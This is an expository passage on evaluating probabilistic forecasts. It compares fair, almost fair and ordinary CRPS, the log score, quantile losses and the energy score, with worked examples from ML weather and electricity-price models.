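This also means that the fair CRPS can fail to penalize a member far from the outcome. Suppose the outcome is 3 and the members are 3, 3 and 100. Every pair contains a member equal to the outcome, so the fair CRPS is zero, and it would still be zero if the third member were a million. In general, when all members but one equal the outcome, the remaining member can take any value without affecting the score.

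Exact matches are unlikely with real numbers of high precision, but Lang and colleagues point out that developers usually train neural networks with coarsely rounded numbers, which makes matches more likely. For AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's ensemble model, they therefore introduced the *almost fair CRPS*, a weighted average of the two versions:

α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × ordinary CRPS.

This multiplies the spread term of the fair CRPS by 1 − ε, where ε = (1 − α)/M. They set α to 0.95. The ensemble 1, 2, 4 then scores 0.35, and the ensemble 3, 3, 100 scores 0.54 instead of zero, so moving the stray member closer to the other two lowers the score again. The remaining bias towards narrow ensembles is slight. In the normal example above, the best standard deviation is 0.95 with two members and 0.98 with four.

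### Why some papers report the uncorrected score

Despite these advantages, two papers from Google DeepMind and Google Research train on the fair CRPS but report the ordinary one. One of them, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), introduced FGN, which combines four separately trained networks. Its evaluation used 56 members, 14 from each network. The correction in the fair CRPS assumes that members are independent draws, and fixing the number per network breaks that assumption.

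Each member comes from the same network as 13 of the other 55 members, or 23.6%. With independent draws from the four networks, the share would be 25%. Members from different networks tend to lie further apart than members from the same one, so the average distance between members is slightly too large, which makes the fair CRPS slightly too good.

Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report the ordinary CRPS in *WeatherNext 3* for the same reason. Their model, a successor to FGN, uses two networks and 64 members. They add that the ordinary score describes the forecast users get, which is a finite ensemble. The fair score estimates how good the forecast would be with unlimited members. It may be more useful for comparing model designs, while the ordinary score may be preferable for choosing between forecast services.

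Rasp and colleagues note that the difference between the fair and ordinary CRPS is small with around 50 members, but it can still matter when the scores come from different papers. Kossaifi and colleagues report the fair CRPS and Alet and colleagues the ordinary CRPS, both for 56 members. Two identical, calibrated ensembles scored in these two ways would differ by 1.8%. By comparison, WeatherNext 3 improves on its predecessor by only about 5% for most quantities above the surface.

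Mixing versions can also be reasonable. Rasp and colleagues obtained only 48 members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at the finest resolution, so they scored that ensemble with the fair CRPS and the 64 members of their own model, WeatherNext 3, with the ordinary version. If anything, this puts WeatherNext 3 at a disadvantage, by about 1.6% for a calibrated ensemble, so it can't explain the model's lead.

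### Training with two to four members

To train a model on the CRPS, a developer runs the network two or more times from the same past state of the atmosphere, with different random noise each time. The loss compares the resulting ensemble members with the state that followed, separately for each variable at each grid point, and averages the results. Extra members need more memory and computing time, especially when the forecast covers many steps, so developers use few of them.

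Two members are enough for training, even though they describe a distribution poorly, because the fair CRPS has the right expected value and the sampling noise in each update averages out over hundreds of thousands of updates. The expected loss is lowest when the members follow the true distribution, so the model also learns the right spread. Even for a perfect model, the outcome lies between the two members only a third of the time, since any of three independent draws is equally likely to be the middle one. If the model makes its members too similar, the outcome falls between them less often. If it spreads them too widely, both will sometimes land far from the outcome on the same side, which gives a large loss.

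After training, the model can generate as many ensemble members as the user's computing resources allow. AIFSgaia, a model based on AIFS-CRPS and described on an ECMWF website, was trained with four members and makes forecasts with 200.

The stray-member problem has mattered more in some studies than in others, and the almost fair CRPS is one of several workable remedies. Bonev and colleagues found that the fair CRPS sometimes made training unstable, but only early on. They therefore began with the ordinary CRPS and 16 members, enough to limit the loss of spread. This stage took 78 hours on 1,024 graphics processors. They then switched to the fair CRPS with two members, and later four, for the stages in which the model runs forward on its own output. FGN and WeatherNext 3 used the fair CRPS with two members throughout training. Kossaifi and colleagues also used two members without the almost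 fair mixture, and they attribute their stable training to an additional loss on the strength of waves of different lengths.

A harder problem is that training matches a network's spread to its errors on the training data, which are usually smaller than its errors on new data, so the ensemble has too little spread in real forecasts. Rasp and colleagues counter this with a form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. During training, both members have the same parts switched off, so dropout can't create spread between them. During forecasting, each member gets its own random selection, which adds spread that training did not account for. Even so, their forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and size had less spread than those of the model's predecessor. The CRPS-trained version of ATLAS also remained underdispersed.

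Another limitation of the loss is that it checks only the marginal distributions, not how neighbouring points depend on each other. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) demonstrated this in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, using forecasts made of sine waves in random positions. The averaged fair CRPS was the same whether or not the forecast waves matched the true waves in length. When they trained AIFS-CRPS with an extra loss that treated large and small scales separately, its forecasts became more realistic at small scales, but the CRPS hardly changed.

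The main attraction of CRPS training over diffusion is faster forecasting, because the trained model makes each forecast step in a single pass. Kossaifi and colleagues report that the CRPS-trained version of ATLAS took 3.3 seconds per step on one graphics processor, while the diffusion version took 88 seconds.

It is less clear which method gives better forecasts. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that AIFS-CRPS was more accurate than diffusion-based models in tests. Kossaifi and colleagues got a different result when they trained three versions of ATLAS and compared each with GenCast. A version based on stochastic interpolants, a method related to diffusion, had the clearest advantage during the first week. The CRPS-trained version was worse than GenCast for the first two days and better at around eight to ten days. It was not consistently the best even on the CRPS, the measure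 closest to its training loss.

### AIFS-CRPS against a physics-based ensemble

AIFS-CRPS is one of the most thorough tests of this kind of training. It has 229 million parameters and forecasts in six-hour steps. At each step it receives new random numbers at every point of its internal grid and uses them to shift and rescale the values passing through the network. Lang and colleagues started all members of a training forecast from the same state, so the members differed only because of this noise.

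Training began with single steps, for 300,000 updates, and then moved to gradually longer forecasts of up to three days. The data came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2017. A final stage used more recent analyses from ECMWF's operational system. One version of the model had a grid spacing of about 110 km and used four ensemble members in training. The other had a spacing of about 30 km and used two members to reduce computation.

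For the evaluation, Lang and colleagues ran a 50-member, 15-day forecast twice a day from February to September 2024. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also had 50 members, on a much finer grid of 9 km. Both systems started from the same set of perturbed initial states. Because the ensembles were the same size, the penalty for having only 50 members was about the same for both.

AIFS-CRPS had a better CRPS than the 9 km physics-based ensemble for most variables above the surface, typically by 5% to 20%. This held for both versions, including the one with a 110 km grid, partly because the forecasts were compared on a common 1.5° grid, which removes much of the fine detail that a 9 km model can provide. Resolution mattered more when the forecasts were compared with weather station measurements. The coarse version was better than the physics-based ensemble for temperature in some regions but worse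 for rainfall, while the finer version was better for most surface variables. The finer version's rainfall forecasts were better for about eight days and then worse, probably because its ensemble had too little spread.

AIFS-CRPS could also do worse than the physics-based ensemble at altitudes of roughly 16 km and higher, where the pressure is 100 hPa or less. This is because its training loss weighted each level in proportion to its pressure, so errors at 100 hPa counted only a tenth as much as errors near the ground. The coarse version had a minimum weight of 0.2 and had less of this problem. Even when the score is strictly proper, a model does best on what its loss emphasizes when a developer adds up scores for many variables.

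The results also depended on which data were treated as the truth. For wind and temperature about 1.5 km up, Lang and colleagues found that the finer version looked worse than the coarse one against ECMWF's analysis, but much better against weather balloon measurements.

They also ran 46-day forecasts with the coarse version, using eight members and 260 starting dates. With only eight members, the ordinary CRPS of a calibrated ensemble would be inflated by 12.5%, so they used the fair version. AIFS-CRPS beat the physics-based model for many variables, although it had never trained on forecasts longer than three days. Much of the advantage came from a more accurate average climate. After they removed each model's average error, AIFS-CRPS was still clearly ahead at two to three weeks, but the two models were about equal beyond that.

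ECMWF has run a version of the model operationally since July 2025 and upgraded it in May 2026. Rasp and colleagues compared the upgraded version with WeatherNext 3, which was also trained on the CRPS, over six weeks in the summer of 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on average for upper-level variables in the first week of the forecast. Six weeks is a short test, and the two models used slightly different analyses as the truth, but WeatherNext 3 was better on every upper-level variable.

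### Scoring with a few quantiles

Outside meteorology, many forecasting models issue a short list of quantiles instead of an ensemble. This is common for time-series foundation models, which train on large collections of data from many fields and then forecast series they have not seen before. Benchmarks for these models often replace the CRPS with the *weighted quantile loss*. To compute it, an evaluator adds up the quantile losses over all forecasts at each of K levels, averages over the levels, doubles the result and divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes:

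(2/K) Σ (quantile losses) / Σ |outcomes|.

The numerator approximates the CRPS by replacing the integral over all levels with an average over a few. Dividing by the size of the outcomes removes the units, so a benchmark can combine electricity prices with hospital admissions. This division works poorly for quantities whose zero point is arbitrary or whose values are often close to zero. For example, the same temperature forecasts would get a much lower score in kelvin than in degrees Celsius.

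A common choice is the nine levels 10%, 20%, …, 90%. For the ensemble 1, 2, 4 and the outcome 3, the average over these levels is 0.733 before the division, while the exact CRPS is 0.667. For a perfect forecast of a normally distributed quantity, it exceeds the exact CRPS by 9% on average. The average is too high because the nine levels leave out the extremes, where the quantile loss is smallest. Values based on different sets of levels are therefore not comparable with each other or with the CRPS.

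The more serious omission is in the tails. Suppose a model's 90% quantile for tomorrow's electricity price is €150 per megawatt-hour. The nine-level score is the same whether the remaining 10% of probability lies just above €150 or extends up to €3,000, so a power company worried about price spikes can't use it to evaluate that part of the forecast.

Switching to the full CRPS helps only a little with errors in the tails. If a quantity is normally distributed and a forecast is correct between the 10% and 90% quantiles but allows no values outside them, it scores the same as a perfect forecast at the nine quantile levels. Its expected exact CRPS is higher than a perfect forecast's, but by less than 1%. One remedy is to give extra weight to the thresholds that matter, which is covered with the scores for extreme events.

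*Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues, 2026) used the CRPS itself. It tested two foundation models, Moirai and ChronosX, on hourly electricity prices for the following day in the German–Luxembourg market throughout 2024. The competitors included a normalizing flow, a generative model that transforms simple random numbers into price paths, and a small network followed by a statistical step that fits each quantile by minimizing the quantile loss. The CRPS could compare all of them, although some produce samples, one produces a formula and one produces quantiles.

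| Forecast | CRPS (€ per megawatt-hour) |
|---|---|
| Prices at the same hour on the previous 28 days | 19.90 |
| Moirai (base), without further training | 16.63 |
| Moirai (base), after training on this market | 14.22 |
| ChronosX (small), without further training | 16.25 |
| ChronosX (small), after training on this market | 13.86 |
| Quantile model, trained on this market | 16.87 |
| Quantile model, trained on 14 neighbouring markets | 13.54 |
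| Normalizing flow, trained on this market | 24.23 |

The foundation models beat the simple 28-day record before seeing any data from this market. But the quantile model, with about 115,000 parameters compared with ChronosX's 46 million, caught up once it had data from neighbouring markets. The normalizing flow did worse than the 28-day record even though it trained on the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities. Lettner and colleagues point out that strict propriety concerns expected scores. A model can still be miscalibrated if it has limited data, or if prices behave differently in the test year than in the training period, which here included the 2022 energy crisis. They trained each model only once and treat differences below about €0.5 as too small to rank, so ChronosX and the better quantile model are effectively tied.

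## The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the outcome:

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y),

where f is the density of the predictive distribution F. When the outcome is one of a few categories, f(y) is a probability. An event with a stated chance of 50% then costs the forecaster 0.69 if it happens, and one with a stated chance of 1% costs 4.61. These values use natural logarithms, and their unit is the *nat*.

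For a continuous quantity, the density depends on the units of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and so adds 4.61 to every score, but the differences between forecasters' scores stay the same. A log score therefore means little without another to compare it with.

The sum of the log scores over an archive is minus the logarithm of the product of the densities. That product is the *likelihood* of the outcomes under the forecasts, so choosing a model's parameters to minimize the log score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. If one forecaster beats another by an average of 0.1 nats per case over 100 cases, the joint density she gave the outcomes is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the other's.

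Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, cite a 1933 result about this ratio by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. If a test must decide which of two distributions produced some data, no test with the same rate of false alarms is more powerful than one based on the likelihood ratio. This is a strong argument for the log score wherever a model supplies a density.

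The divergence of the log score is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

∫ g(y) log(g(y)/f(y)) dy,

where g is the true density. It is the average, over the outcomes that really occur, of the logarithm of how many times too low the forecast density was.

### Locality

The log score depends on the forecast only through its density at the outcome, a property called *locality*. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20.5 °C. One forecast spreads its probability evenly between 20 and 22 °C. Another spreads half evenly between 20 and 21 °C and half evenly between 40 and 41 °C. Both give the outcome a density of 0.5 per degree, so both have a log score of 0.69, but their CRPS values are 0.29 °C and 5.04 °C.

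José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under mild conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. Suppose a forecast with density f scores s(f(y)) when the outcome is y. If the true density is g, the expected score is ∫ g(y) s(f(y)) dy, and adding a little density at y changes it at the rate g(y) s′(f(y)). For a proper score, f = g is the best forecast, so moving a little probability from one value to another can't improve the expected score there. This requires g(y) s′(g(y)) to be the same at every y. The slope s′(u) is then proportional to 1/u, so s is a logarithm. Yes-or-no events are an exception because the stated chance of rain also fixes the chance of no rain, which makes the Brier score local too.

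Bernardo thought locality was right in principle. In a passage that Gneiting and Raftery quote, he argued that a scientist reporting conclusions should be judged on "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". Atmospheric scientists disagreed and wanted credit for near misses. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, conclude that the choice is ultimately subjective. It is less subjective when the forecast serves a known decision. The second temperature forecast would badly mislead someone choosing clothes for the day, and a score for that use should reflect this.

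Locality also makes the log score easy to compute for a language model. The score needs only the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed, while many other scores need a sum over every text that might have followed. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, mention this as one reason language modelling uses the log score almost exclusively.

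### Forecasts that are too wide or too narrow

In Du's example, the log score favoured a forecast twice as wide as the truth, while the CRPS favoured one half as wide. To see why, let outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecast be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its log score is

½ log(2π) + log σ + y²/(2σ²).

The average of y² is 1, so the expected log score is 0.919 + log σ + 1/(2σ²).

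For the CRPS, the difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is normal with variance 1 + σ², and the difference between two draws from the forecast is normal with variance 2σ². The average size of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Subtracting half the second average from the first gives an expected CRPS of

[√(2(1 + σ²)) − σ]/√π.

| Forecast standard deviation | Expected log score | Excess over the truth | Expected CRPS | Excess over the truth |
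|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.81 | 0.610 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.32 | 0.656 | 0.092 |

Single outcomes show why the log score favors the wide forecast. The wide forecast's density is always at least half the true density, so its log score is never more than log 2, or 0.69, worse than the correct forecast's. The narrow forecast's log score has no such limit. It is 5.3 worse than the correct forecast's if the outcome is 2 and 12.8 worse if the outcome is 3. Under the CRPS, the narrow forecast is never more than 0.28 worse, however far out the outcome lands, because the CRPS grows in proportion to the distance.

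Buchweitz and colleagues prove that a forecast with half the true spread always gets a better expected CRPS than one with double the true spread. The CRPS divergence, ∫ (F − G)² dz, stays the same if the forecast and the truth swap places. It also has the units of the forecast quantity, so doubling the scale of both distributions doubles it. Forecasting a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 is therefore as bad as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2, which is twice as bad as forecasting 0.5 when the truth is 1. This proof does not require a normal distribution. Under the log score, which forecast does better depends on the shape of the distribution. The wide forecast scores better for normal, exponential and several other common families, but the two score equally for the Cauchy distribution, and the narrow forecast scores better for the inverse gamma.

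The comparisons above treat halving and doubling the standard deviation as errors of equal size. If the two wrong standard deviations were 0.5 and 1.5, each off by 0.5, the CRPS would also favour the wider forecast, which would score 0.592 against 0.610 for the narrower one.

The effect shows up in real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states on both scores. The four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. The researchers had to convert the submitted quantiles into densities, and the log score is sensitive to how the conversion fills in the tails. But an experiment with 30 climate models gave the same pattern. After correcting the means, the researchers found wherever a model's distribution of maximum summer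 temperatures was too wide by some factor and made it too narrow by the same factor. This improved the average CRPS divergence for all 30 models. Making the too-narrow distributions too wide improved the Kullback–Leibler divergence for all 30.

The choice of score also affects training when a model can't represent the truth. Suppose an outcome's standard deviation is 0.5 on half of all days and 2 on the rest, but the forecaster can't tell which days are which and has to forecast a normal distribution centred on 0. Her best standard deviation is 1.46 under the log score and 1.15 under the CRPS.

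### Outcomes that the forecast all but ruled out

If a forecast gives the outcome a density of zero, its log score is infinite, and the average score stays infinite however good later forecasts are. Buchweitz and colleagues cite two opposing views of this penalty. Riccardo Benedetti (2010) regarded it as a virtue because it makes forecasters think carefully about every possible event. Reinhard Selten (1998) objected that forecasters would have to invent tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite loss.

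Benedetti's case is strongest for rare events. Suppose an accident has a true probability of one in a thousand and a forecaster says one in a million. Her expected Brier score is only 0.1% worse than if she had stated the true probability, while her expected log score is about 75% worse. Anyone insuring against the accident would want the score to show this error.

But the log score penalizes a forecast in the same way whether the forecast or the measurement is wrong. Suppose we compare the correct forecast above, which has standard deviation 1, with the one that has standard deviation 2, and a faulty sensor reports a value of 10. On the log score, this one reading cancels the advantage that the correct forecast would normally build up over 116 cases. On the CRPS, it cancels the advantage from about six. When observations are unreliable or the archive is small, the average log score may therefore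 depend mostly on a handful of cases, so it makes sense to inspect them before trusting the average.

Rounded data cause a different problem. If temperatures are recorded to a tenth of a degree, a forecaster can squeeze the probability for each tenth into a spike a hundredth as wide. This multiplies the density at every possible reading by 100 and lowers the log score by 4.61, although the forecast contains no new information. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a forecasting competition in 2005. One remedy is to score the probability of the whole rounding interval. Another is to add uniform random noise to the data before computing the density, which is common for images with whole-number pixel values. Rainfall also needs separate treatment, because the probability of exactly zero rain is positive and the distribution therefore has no ordinary density there. The CRPS handles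 all these cases without adjustment.

### Which generative models supply a density

For an autoregressive model with an explicit formula for each step, the log score of a complete path is the sum of the log scores of its steps. Scoring the state on a single day, such as day ten, requires the marginal density for that day. An evaluator can estimate it by simulating many paths up to day nine and averaging the densities the model then gives for day ten.

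A normalizing flow turns its random numbers z into a forecast x by a reversible function. To find the density at an outcome, the evaluator runs the function backwards, takes the density of the resulting z and divides by the factor by which the function stretches space there. If x = 2z, for example, the density of x is half that of z. When the forecast covers many quantities, the stretching factor is the determinant of a large matrix of derivatives, so developers design flows to make it quick to compute.

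The density is harder to compute for diffusion models, because countless sequences of random denoising steps can produce the same forecast. One solution replaces the random steps with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which carries each noise sample to a forecast along a smooth, fixed path. The evaluator follows the path back from the outcome to the noise and adds up the stretching along the way, as for a flow. The result is the density of forecasts made with the ODE, with some numerical error. If the network is imperfect, this density can differ from that of forecasts made with random steps.

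The other solution is to compute an upper bound on the log score by comparing each denoising step with the ideal step and adding up the mismatches. The bound never makes a model look better than its true score would, but the model with the lower bound does not necessarily have the lower log score.

Energy-based models specify a density only up to an unknown constant. The *Hyvärinen score* can still evaluate them because it uses the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome instead of its height, so the constant cancels. The score is strictly proper for sufficiently smooth densities. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how minimizing this score, known as score matching, became the basis for training diffusion models.

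Noise-driven networks such as AIFS-CRPS give only samples, as do generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated samples from real data. Some of these models have no density at all. If a network turns 30 random numbers into a map with a million values, its possible maps form a 30-dimensional surface in a million-dimensional space, and the real outcome will almost never lie exactly on it.

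### Estimating a density from samples

An evaluator who has only samples from a forecast has to estimate a density before computing the log score. A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump, usually a normal curve, on each sample and averages the bumps. According to *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), kernel density estimation is the only method that the scoringRules package for R provides for computing the log score from samples.

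The score depends heavily on the width of the bumps. A common rule sets it to 1.06 times the ensemble's standard deviation, divided by the fifth root of the number of members. For a perfect normal ensemble, this makes the estimated distribution about 20% too wide with ten members and 11% too wide with fifty. The tails are a bigger problem. If the outcome lies well outside the ensemble, its estimated density comes almost entirely from the edge of the nearest bump. The score then depends on which shape of bump the evaluator chose, because a normal bump gives a large but finite score and a bump with a hard edge gives an infinite one.

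Adding members improves a kernel estimate only slowly. Krüger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with forecasts drawn from a known distribution that had slightly heavier tails than a normal one. Under the log score, the quality of the kernel estimates varied widely between runs, even with large samples. Averaging formula-based densities, as in the day-ten example, worked far better, and an average of 50 typically scored better than a kernel estimate from 20,000 samples. Krüger and colleagues also proved that the CRPS of a growing sample approaches the right value for any distribution with a finite mean, but their proof for the log score needs much stricter conditions.

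A simpler approach is to fit a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean m and standard deviation s. Apart from constants, the resulting log score is the *Dawid–Sebastiani score*,

log s² + (y − m)²/s².

It is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's mean and variance. In the east-or-west wind example, a correct forecast gets the same score as a bell curve centred on calm with a standard deviation of 1.

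Small ensembles do badly on this score because some of them have a very small s by chance. The table shows this effect for ensembles of independent draws from the true distribution, here a normal with standard deviation 1.

| Members | Expected log score with a fitted normal distribution |
|---|---|
| 3 | infinite |
| 5 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 1.44 |
| Unlimited | 1.42 |

A perfect five-member ensemble thus scores worse than a stated normal distribution with twice the right standard deviation, which scores 1.74.

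For several quantities at once, the Dawid–Sebastiani score replaces s² with the covariance matrix, which describes how the quantities vary together. The formula uses the inverse of this matrix. A covariance matrix estimated from 50 ensemble members has no inverse for 50 or more quantities, so the score cannot be used for a whole weather map without further assumptions.

Kernel estimates also fail when a forecast covers many quantities. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, tested them on a normal distribution fitted to image patches of only 6 by 6 pixels. Even with very many samples, the estimated likelihood was far from the true one.

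The estimates may not even rank models correctly. Theis and colleagues compared the estimated log-likelihoods of several models on a standard set of handwritten digits, where higher is better. Real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, reached 243 nats. A crude model that could only repeat 10,000 averaged images reached 313, although its true log score is infinite, the worst possible value. This is probably because an average of similar images is often closer to a new image than another real image is.

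*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes annealed importance sampling as two orders of magnitude more accurate than kernel estimates. The method starts from a simpler distribution and gradually approaches the model's. It works only for some models because it needs access to the model's inner workings, not just its samples.

### Likelihood and realistic samples

A good log score does not guarantee realistic samples when there are many quantities. Theis and colleagues show this with an argument that van den Oord and Joni Dambre had published earlier. Take a good model with density p and replace 99% of its samples with samples from a bad one, such as white noise, with density q. The density of the mixture is 0.01p + 0.99q, which is at least 0.01p. Its log score is therefore at most

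−log(0.01p) = −log p + log 100,

so the damage is never more than log 100, or about 4.61 nats.

A loss of 4.61 would be very large for a single temperature, since the perfect forecast in the normal example averages 1.42. But the limit stays at 4.61 as the number of quantities grows, while the total log score grows roughly in proportion to that number. Theis and colleagues note that the scores of different models can differ by thousands of nats on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. A model could therefore score much better than its competitors even if 99% of its samples were noise.

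A loss of 4.61 nats means that the good model gave the outcome 100 times as much density, and an evaluator comparing only these two models would notice it at once. The evaluator would miss it when comparing models whose scores differ by much more for other reasons, or when dividing the score by the number of pixels.

Conversely, a model that stores its training images and reproduces them with imperceptible noise has excellent samples but a terrible log score on new images. Mixing 99% of this model with 1% of a good one gives realistic samples almost every time, and the mixture's log score is again at most 4.61 nats worse than the good model's.

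Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture with noise can still work well for filling in the missing part of an image. The visible pixels are far more probable under the good model, so conditioning on them gives that model nearly all the weight. A forecaster who samples whole future states can't reweight the mixture this way, because she draws the ensemble before any of the outcome is known. About 99 of 100 members would be noise, and the estimated chance of rain would be worthless. It is therefore important to score the samples themselves when forecasts are used as ensembles, even if the model also supplies a density.

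Later work still makes this argument, but its results in practice are less extreme. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the argument to explain why likelihood can be inadequate for high-dimensional data. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) compares likelihood with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones in features extracted by an image-recognition network. Models with a better likelihood often had a slightly worse FID. But among models with similar likelihoods, the paper's own method had both the best likelihood and the best FID, so improving one does not have to harm the other.

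## Scoring several quantities at once

A weather map or a path of electricity prices contains many quantities, and people often need to know how they vary together. Marcotte and colleagues give the example of someone who manages several solar plants. She decides a day ahead which plants to shut down for maintenance and how much electricity to sell, and she pays a heavy fine for any shortfall. If the forecast ignores how the plants' outputs depend on each other, she may run only plants in one area, where a single bank of cloud could cover them all. Her plan could fail even if the forecast for each individual plant were perfect.

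### Why the average CRPS misses dependence

The usual way to score a map is to compute the CRPS at each place and take the average. Suppose two neighbouring towns always get the same amount of rain, either 0 mm or 2 mm with equal chance. One ensemble has the members (0, 0) and (2, 2), where each pair gives the rain in the two towns, and another has (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both ensembles contain the values 0 and 2 for each town, so both have a CRPS of 0.5 mm in each town, whichever amount falls. But every member of the second ensemble has rain in exactly one town, which never happens.

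The second ensemble is a shuffled version of the first, in which the members' values are randomly reordered, separately at each place. Shuffling preserves every marginal distribution but destroys the dependence between places. The average CRPS stays the same because the CRPS at each place depends only on which values the ensemble contains there.

### The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery proposed the *energy score* as an extension of the CRPS to several quantities. It replaces the difference between two numbers with the distance between two points:

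ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Here y is the list of all the observed values, and X and X′ are independent draws from the joint forecast. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For an ensemble with members x₁, …, x_M, the score is

(1/M) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖.

Replacing M² with M(M − 1) gives a fair version, as with the CRPS.

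Suppose both towns stay dry. The members of the first ensemble are 0 and 2.83 mm from the outcome, or 1.41 mm on average. Both members of the shuffled ensemble are 2 mm away. The spread term is 0.71 for both ensembles, so the first scores 0.71 and the shuffled one 1.29. The scores are the same if it rains in both towns.

*Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) notes that the energy score, like the CRPS, has the units of the observations and allows direct comparison with single-valued forecasts. If the quantities have different units, the evaluator has to rescale them first, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distance. The spread term can also be slow to compute, because sorting the members doesn't speed it up as it does for the CRPS. An ensemble of 10,000 price paths has about 50 million pairs. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel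 and Berk (2019) suggest using only some of the pairs when the ensemble is large.

The energy score belongs to a family called *kernel scores*, which replace the distance with some other measure of dissimilarity d(x, x′). If Y follows the true distribution, the divergence of such a score is

E d(X, Y) − ½ E d(X, X′) − ½ E d(Y, Y′).

The score is therefore proper only if a draw from the forecast and a draw from the truth are, on average, at least as dissimilar as two draws from the same distribution. With straight-line distance, twice the divergence is called the *energy distance*. Rizzo and Székely state in *Energy distance* that it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the energy score is strictly proper.

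Raising the distance to any power between 0 and 2 also gives a strictly proper score, and low powers suit distributions with heavy tails. At a power of 2, the score reduces to the squared error of the ensemble mean and is no longer strictly proper. The CRPS is the kernel score for a single quantity with ordinary distance, and it becomes the Brier score when outcomes are 0 or 1.

The energy score is, up to a constant factor, the average CRPS over all weighted sums of the quantities, with every direction of the weight vector counted equally. These sums include the total and the difference between any two quantities. The average CRPS over places uses only the weightings that pick out a single place. The energy score also reflects dependence between places, because the spread of a sum or difference depends on the correlation.

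### How little the energy score changes

A forecast with the wrong dependence between the quantities always has a worse expected energy score than the true distribution, but the difference may be small. Pinson and Tastu (2013) tested the score on pairs of normally distributed quantities. They concluded that it distinguishes well between forecasts with different means but is less sensitive to errors in variance, and especially in correlation. According to Ziel and Berk, this result made researchers and practitioners sceptical about using the score.

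Ziel and Berk repeated the experiment with two quantities, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by only about 5%. A direct calculation gives an increase from 0.843 to 0.884. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* mentions that the score changes by only 7% even in the worst case, when the forecast has no correlation and the true correlation is perfect.

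The change is small because most of the energy score is entropy, which is the same for every forecast. Averaging over weightings also dilutes the error. In Ziel and Berk's example, the forecast standard deviation of the sum is 1.61 when it should be 0.63. This is a serious error, but the forecast is nearly right for the many weightings dominated by one quantity.

The dilution gets worse as the number of quantities grows. For many normally distributed quantities with correct marginals, the relative increase in the energy score is approximately one eighth of the average squared error in the correlations, taken over all pairs. On a large map, most pairs of places are far apart and nearly uncorrelated, so a forecast can be badly wrong about neighbours with little effect on this average. Suppose 1,000 places form 100 separate groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two places in the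 same group. A forecast that treats all the places as independent will have an energy score only about 0.07% worse than that of the true distribution.

### A small change can still be detectable

Ziel and Berk point out that the relative change in a score is a poor guide to whether the score can separate two forecasts, partly because it depends on arbitrary constants. In their example, the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which leaves out a constant from the log score of a fitted normal distribution, rose by about 175%. Restoring that constant would cut the increase to about 36%, although the difference between the two forecasts' scores would be the same.

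What matters is how large the difference is compared with its random variation. Marcotte and colleagues measure this as *statistical power*, the probability of detecting an error that is really there. For each case, they subtract the score of a forecast drawn from the true distribution from the score of the faulty forecast. If this difference has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average over n independent cases has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With a false alarm rate of 5%, an 80% chance of detecting the error requires about

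n = 6.2 (σ/μ)²

cases. A 5% change in the score may therefore take a handful of cases to detect, or thousands.

Ziel and Berk used 512 cases, each with 16,384 draws from the forecast. When the true correlation was zero, the faulty forecast's energy score was about four standard errors worse than the true forecast's once the forecast correlation reached −0.5 or 0.4. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which suits normal distributions particularly well, reached that gap at −0.4 and 0.4. The energy score was therefore almost as good at detecting the error, even though its relative change was much smaller. Four standard errors in 512 cases means that μ is 0.18 times σ, so about 200 independent cases would have given an 80% chance of detection.

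They also designed a score to react more strongly to dependence. It multiplies the CRPS by an energy score computed on the *copula*, the part of a joint distribution that remains after removing the marginals. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, this score rose by 12% instead of 5%. But it was worse than the ordinary energy score at separating the forecasts.

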